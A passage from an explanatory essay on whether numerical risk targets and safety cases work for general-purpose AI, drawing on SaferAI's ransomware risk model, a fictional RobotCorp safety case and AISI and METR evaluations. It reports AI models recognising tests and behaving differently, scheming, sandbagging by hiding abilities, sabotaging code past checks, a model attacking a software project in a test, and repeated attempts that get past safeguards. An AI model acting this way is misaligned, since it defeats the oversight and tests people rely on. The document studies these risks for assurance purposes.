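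They therefore use the numbers mainly to compare arguments, find weak points and decide how much effort a system deserves. Rushby (2017) gives an example from civil aviation, where guidance sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for software at level D, three levels below. If meeting all 71 makes an argument convincing, meeting only 26 must make it less convincing, and regulators need some idea of how much less. To show a low failure rate, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to state the probability in the claim itself and support it with evidence.

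### True, false or uncertain

Other researchers have responded to the dispute by doing without confidence figures. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, object that a probability does not show how much its author knew when choosing it, though they take no position on the merits of the numerical methods. They rate each basic claim as true, false or uncertain, and allow "true" or "false" only when the evidence is consistent and representative, its interpretation is uncontroversial, and its source and methods are trustworthy. Engineers can also treat a claim as an assumption if they have a reliable way to enforce it or to notice when it stops being true.

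One example applies the method to software that looks for cracks in photographs of a structure. The claim is that the software detects cracks as well as experts who inspect the structure in person. The software and the experts find about the same share of cracks in the same photographs. But experts may find more cracks on site than in photographs, and nobody has settled whether they do. However good the test result is, the step from the photographs to the real structure is therefore uncertain, and so is the main claim, though averaging confidence across the argument's steps could have hidden this.

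Hafver and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the method on real cases. They say their rule could be turned into a formula with probabilities, but they advise against it because the result would look more precise than the knowledge behind it.

Their rule has the opposite weakness to multiplication, because it ignores how small doubts add up. If ten necessary claims each meet the criteria for "true" but have a 5% chance of being wrong, the rule rates the conclusion as true, even though the chance that all ten are right could be as low as 50%.

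## Do numerical risk targets work for general-purpose AI models?

Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, lack the advantages that engineers have when they set a risk target for a stop-sign detector. Those engineers know what the detector is for and roughly where the car will drive. They can count missed signs, and the signs are not designed to defeat the camera.

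The same general-purpose model may draft a contract, write software for a factory and answer a chemist's questions, and its failure rate on contracts is weak evidence of its failure rate on factory software. Pai's formula for the probability of failure adds up a model's wrong responses, weighted by how often each input occurs. Nobody can supply those frequencies for a general-purpose model, because developers sell access to other companies, which find new uses for it, and people change what they ask as models improve.

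The most serious harms have also never happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with new medicines. A regulator may not know how often a drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like. With the most capable AI models, analysts cannot even list all the events whose probabilities they want to know. Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years without a catastrophe, but by the zero-failure bound, this shows only that the rate is probably below about three catastrophes every four years. Even that assumes the risk has stayed constant while the models changed.

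Unlike fog that impairs a detector, people who want dangerous help from a model deliberately search for weaknesses in its safeguards. Suppose a safeguard stops 99.9% of harmful requests. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. If that person publishes what worked, the safeguard may fail almost every time for everyone who copies it, even though the model has not changed. Forecasts of rare outputs, such as those by Jones and colleagues, do not cover such deliberate attempts.

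Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In a July 2026 test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, replayed the scenario with other models and published the results as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The lower rate could come from better behaviour or from recognising the test, and repeating the test would not show which.

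### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as giving a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon. Once a model reaches it, the developer has to add stronger safeguards. A risk threshold limits how likely a given harm can be. For example, it might allow at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that the model contributes to an attack that kills more than 1,000 people.

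Developers' safety frameworks mostly use capability thresholds. Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels, and OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities on a scale that includes "Critical". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares these levels to the safety integrity levels used for cars and industrial equipment. Both kinds of level indicate how much protection developers should provide, but not how often harm will occur.

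The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, takes a similar approach. Signatories define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, and may add estimates of risk. They also have to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but can do so in words. The code singles out four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation.

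Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, want developers to measure risk directly. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out that capabilities are only the source of risk. Two equally capable hacking models pose very different risks if one is free to download and the other is available only to 50 vetted security companies. Two abilities that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. And a developer who has not estimated the risk cannot say how much a safeguard reduces it, or whether the reduction is enough.

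They also argue that numerical predictions make it easier to learn from mistakes. Almost any outcome fits a prediction that a model will "significantly" increase cybercrime. But if a developer predicts a tenfold increase and losses stay flat, someone has to find out which assumption was wrong.

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions, since capabilities are easier to measure than risk. Carmakers do something similar when they turn a limit on deaths per hour into a miss rate for a detector. For a language model, though, the calculation also has to account for what criminals decide to do.

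### A ransomware model in dollars per year

The SaferAI method has six steps. Analysts choose scenarios, break each into quantities they can estimate, and estimate those quantities for a world without AI. They then choose tests that indicate what a model can do, ask experts how each level of ability would change the quantities, and combine the answers by simulation.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, moderately skilled criminal groups attack small businesses with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Without AI, the estimate is

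10 groups × 200 attacks a year × 0.064 chance of success × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

That is 128 successful attacks out of 2,000. The chance of success is the product of the probabilities of the attack's steps. Several of these are between 50% and 90%, so few steps are real obstacles by themselves, but most attacks fail at some step. Each probability is conditional on success in the previous step, so multiplying them does not require the steps to be independent.

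The damage is about $650,000 for recovery plus $165,000 for ransom, assuming that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. Such inputs are uncertain even without AI. Security companies have published average ransom payments, for businesses of all sizes, from about $550,000 to $3.9 million, depending on the security company and the year.

Murray and colleagues estimated that the ten groups would collect about $21 million a year in ransom, which they scaled up to about $600 million for the whole criminal industry. For comparison, Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments, reported $813 million in ransom for 2024. The agreement is encouraging, but the scaling assumes a workforce of about 3,000 criminals, and ransom makes up only a fifth of the estimated damage.

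Murray and colleagues also tested whether expert review would catch mistakes. They altered three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity specialist, and warned him that some values might be false. He objected to all three. For one step, they had raised the estimate from 50% to 85%, and he suggested 60%. A specialist can apparently spot a large error, but smaller ones compound when probabilities are multiplied. If the estimates for six steps were each too high by a fifth, their product would be about three times the correct value.

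### What the experts estimated

To add AI, the team used two sets of hacking tasks, ranked by difficulty. They asked experts to imagine a model that could reliably do a given task but nothing harder, and to estimate ten quantities, such as how many groups would then attack and how often each step would succeed. With five levels of difficulty, each expert had to make 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence. The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. They discussed their initial estimates in a workshop and then revised them.

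The experts disagreed much more about the number of groups, the number of attacks and the damage than about probabilities, which cannot exceed one. Their disagreement about these quantities grew as the imagined model became more capable. One expert gave a figure only a third as high as the estimate without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that estimate. Another gave the same answer for all five levels.

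This process takes weeks or months for a single scenario, so the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five specialists and estimate the effects of AI in all nine. In the ransomware scenario, where the team could compare human and simulated estimates, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When each set of estimates was multiplied together, the resulting human and simulated figures for how much AI increases the risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The simulated estimates were also uncertain, and with the best AI of October 2025, the 90% range for the number of criminal groups ran from about 4 to 58.

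In two of the nine scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the expected damage. The simulated experts thought that AI tools would sometimes get in the way of skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues also found a cause in the way the experts expressed uncertainty. For quantities with no natural upper limit, the method calculates the average as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose the low, most likely and high estimates without AI are 3, 10 and 100 attacks, for an average of about 24. With AI they are 6, 11 and 20, for an average of about 12. The most likely number rises from 10 to 11, but the average halves because the second range is narrower. A reader who saw only the averages would conclude that AI had made businesses safer.

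Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that critics could say exactly where they disagree. Someone who thinks $102 million is too low can dispute the figure of ten groups or 200 attacks, but it is harder to dispute a rating of "moderate" in this way.

This method does not provide enough information for a developer to decide whether to release a particular model. The estimates assume that criminals have unrestricted use of the AI's abilities, so they do not account for the developer's safeguards. They cover the damage done by all criminals with AI of a certain strength, not the additional damage from one company's product. The nine scenarios do not add up to a total risk, and Murray and colleagues expect the method to underestimate risks dominated by rare, extreme losses. If testers fail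 to bring out a model's full ability, or the model hides it, all the estimates will be too low.

### A safety case with a limit of 1 in 10,000

A risk model estimates harm across society, whereas a safety case can set a limit for one use of an AI model. In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues drafted such a case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. Their fictional company, RobotCorp, makes robots that work alongside people, and its chief executive wants an AI agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software.

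The main claim is that over the next three months the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm. This means a loss of more than $10 million, any death or more than one casualty, counted over the whole life of the robots whose software it helps to write. The authors divide the limit by cause:

| Cause of harm | Share of the limit | Evidence in the case |
|---|---|---|
| People with malicious intent | 1 in 20,000 | None, left to a separate case |
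| The agent's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 | None, left to a separate case |
| The agent's scheming | 1 in 40,000 | Planned controls, with tests still to be done |

Scheming here means the agent deliberately and secretly works against the company's intentions. Scheming and honest mistakes are each assigned half of the 1 in 20,000 risk of harm without human malice.

No data support either division. Nobody has shown that malicious people cause half of such harm, or that scheming is as likely as error. The shares are a budget, like the tenth of the allowance that Pai gives to missed signs, so the lack of data behind them is not in itself a fault. The more important problem is that no evidence so far shows that each cause stays within its share. The total of 1 in 10,000 is no better supported, and Barrett and colleagues include its missing derivation in their own list of unresolved objections.

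The risk budget does not yet add up, either. The paper divides scheming into harm through the robots' software and harm through the company's own computer systems. It does not set a share of the budget for each, but the claim about the robots' software already uses the entire 1 in 40,000, so any risk from the computer systems would push the total over the limit. Giving each half would correct the arithmetic but make the required evidence twice as demanding.

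Three arguments support the claim about the robots' software. The first, which the authors took from Google DeepMind's safety case, is that the agent lacks the ability to sabotage code unnoticed. They found the evidence for this weak, partly because a model that recognises a test might hide what it can do, and they expect to drop the argument. The other two do not depend on the agent's good behaviour. They are that physical limits on the robots would prevent harm even if the software were faulty, and that independent checks would catch harmful code before the company used it.

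The authors plan to measure the checks by planting harmful changes and counting how many get through, but they have not yet said how many may. A rough calculation gives an idea. Assume that the agent makes one attempt at sabotage in the three months, and that the physical limits fail to prevent harm in one in 100 of the cases that get past the checks. If E is the share of harmful changes that the checks catch, then

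(1 − E) × 1/100 ≤ 1/40,000, so E ≥ 99.75%.

The zero-failure bound would require the checks to catch 1,200 planted changes without a miss, a test that a company could run. If the company could not rely on the physical limits, it would need 120,000. In both cases, the planted changes would have to be as hard to detect as the agent's own. If testers asked the agent to write them and it deliberately made them easier to detect, the test would overstate how well the checks work.

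The division by cause also assumes that every harm belongs under exactly one heading, so the paper assigns harms with mixed causes to the dominant one. It then compares the case with British guidance on employees who betray their organisation and identifies possibilities the case had neglected, such as an agent that manipulates an employee or helps an outsider get access. The teams writing the cases on malice and scheming might each leave these possibilities to the other.

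Even a fully supported case would cover only three months. If the company renewed it every quarter for ten years, the permitted risk would add up to about 1 in 250.

During the exercise, Barrett and colleagues changed the decision the case was meant to support. The case now helps the chief executive decide whether to pay for further work on the controls, rather than whether to use the agent. The number is more useful for that purpose because engineers can use it to work out how good the checks have to be. RobotCorp can use a number this way because, unlike the developer of the underlying model, it has a defined use with known products and controls.

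### Harms that nobody has imagined

Risk models and safety cases cover only the scenarios that someone has listed. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but that have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. They propose a method called dark speculation for moving events from the third group to the second. One team writes detailed scenarios, and insurance underwriters give each a probability and a cost. Decision-makers then combine the results, and the process repeats.

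Insurers already do part of what a numerical risk target for AI would require. A US government programme requires them to estimate their losses from a fictional terrorist attack in Atlanta at a specified time and place, although nothing like it has happened there.

In the simplest version of the underlying mathematics, catastrophes arrive at random at some average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. The expected yearly loss is the rate multiplied by the average loss. With invented figures:

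| Kind of event | Chance per year | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents like those already seen | Many each year | Various | $100 million |
| Imagined scenario A | 1 in 100 | $2 billion | $20 million |
| Imagined scenario B | 1 in 1,000 | $50 billion | $50 million |
| Imagined scenario C | 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | $100 million |

An analyst who used only past incidents would report $100 million instead of $270 million. But scenario C contributes as much to the total as all past incidents combined, and its probability is the hardest to estimate. If the underwriters' estimate of that probability is off by up to a factor of ten, the total could be anywhere from $180 million to nearly $1.2 billion.

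Writing scenarios out can also reduce exaggerated fears. A vague worry that AI will "destroy the economy" has no obvious probability, but a detailed account may reveal a very unlikely step. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the scenario writers and the underwriters independent of each other. One reason to agree is that vivid details tend to make a story more convincing, although each added detail makes that exact story less likely. Underwriters therefore have to estimate the probability of all events of the same kind, without counting any event under two scenarios.

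Insurers can price hurricane cover using past storms, but an underwriter assessing scenario C has little to go on beyond SaferAI's nine experts. A team that has described 30 scenarios also does not know whether three or 3,000 remain, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method cannot remove this ignorance. A total calculated this way is better than one that ignores unprecedented events, but it is not an upper limit on the risk.

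### The case for starting with the argument

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, doubt that many quantitative methods from other industries will work for frontier AI, but they object mainly to how AI researchers have used safety cases. In their view, the argument in most of these cases is that a model is safe to release because its developer found nothing wrong in tests just before release. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development to reduce the chance of harm, and tests before release are only one part of that work.

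They illustrate the alternative with a model that might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Developers first look for the source of this ability and find that some of it comes from the training data. They cannot remove every relevant document, so they also train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add safeguards against requests that get past this training. They record the remaining risk, and a named person decides whether to accept it. The safety case then presents evidence from development, release and later use about both this hazard and the risk of a model deceiving its developers.

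A safety argument based on keeping dangerous material out of the training data depends less on how the model behaves in tests. The model has less of that material to draw on, whether or not it recognises a test. Developers still have to find out how much it learned from other sources.

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, also at York, proposed a broader structure in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument considers safety alongside other ethical concerns, joins technical and social evidence, and builds on established safety practice. It covers the whole system in which a narrow or general-purpose model works. Covering the whole system restores the defined use that numerical targets need, as in the RobotCorp example. But a developer who sells one model to millions of customers cannot write a case for every use. Barrett and colleagues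 therefore want developers to supply a safety case for the model as a component, stating when its claims hold, so that customers can build their own cases on it.

Feakins and colleagues also identify a problem with multiplying probability by severity. If a model had even a tiny chance of ending humanity, and the severity of that were infinite, the expected harm would be infinite too. They suggest using the ALARP principle to solve this, since it lets a developer stop when further risk reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. But it doesn't solve the problem as they state it, because if the harm is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate and the developer could never release the model. ALARP helps only if people first agree to treat the harm as finite or set a limit on its probability.

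Arguments from careful development have another weakness in AI, because nobody has evidence comparable to aviation's decades of flights that today's ways of training language models prevent catastrophes. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no established standards from which developers could derive safety requirements. In one of their examples of risk reduction, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, used extra training to reduce scheming from over 10% to under 1%. But a model that had become better at recognising tests could produce the same improvement in test results. Whoever accepts the remaining risk also needs to know how often the model will be used, because at a million tasks a day, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 cases of scheming every day.

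Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to safety cases for a different reason. He thinks they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence of risk throughout development, and that his criticism applies to safety cases written just before release.

### A danger is easier to prove than its absence

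On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or models can practise attacks. The two OpenAI models broke into this one without human help in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The institute says the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability.

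This is strong evidence about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and it did not take a large sample. A single success proves that a model can do something, and repeated success shows that it was not luck. The result is weaker evidence about risk. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. In SaferAI's terms, the test helps estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, under conditions that favour the attacker. It does not measure how many people would attack or how much damage they would do.

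Failure in such a test is much weaker evidence. If a model fails all ten runs, its true success rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. A model with a 1% success rate has a 90% chance of failing all ten. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs had a median cost of $168, so an attacker using a similarly priced model with a 1% success rate could make 100 attempts for about $17,000 and have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Defenders of a real network might notice long before the hundredth attempt, but the ten failed runs are not evidence of that either.

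Beyond the statistical difficulty, a model that fails a test might still succeed with better instructions, more computing power or different tools, or it might be hiding its ability. Negative results also go out of date quickly. In April 2026, a model beat the institute's small, weakly defended network for the first time, and less than eight months later two models could beat the hardest one.

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the claim in October 2026 in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards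 or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The claim rested mostly on what the models could not do, and that support weakens as models improve. Barrett and colleagues expect such arguments to stop working for the most capable systems. A developer would then have to show that its safeguards work or that its models are not misaligned.

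METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This matters because finding nothing is good evidence only if the search would probably have found something. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, and an investigation would detect this 30% of the time. If the investigators find nothing, the chance of misalignment falls only to

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%.

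If the tests would detect misalignment 95% of the time, the chance that the model is misaligned falls to about 1.2%. To lower that chance to 1 in 10,000, the tests would have to detect about 99.96% of misaligned models. Showing this detection rate with 95% confidence would require trying the tests on about 7,500 models known to be misaligned, and they would have to catch every one.
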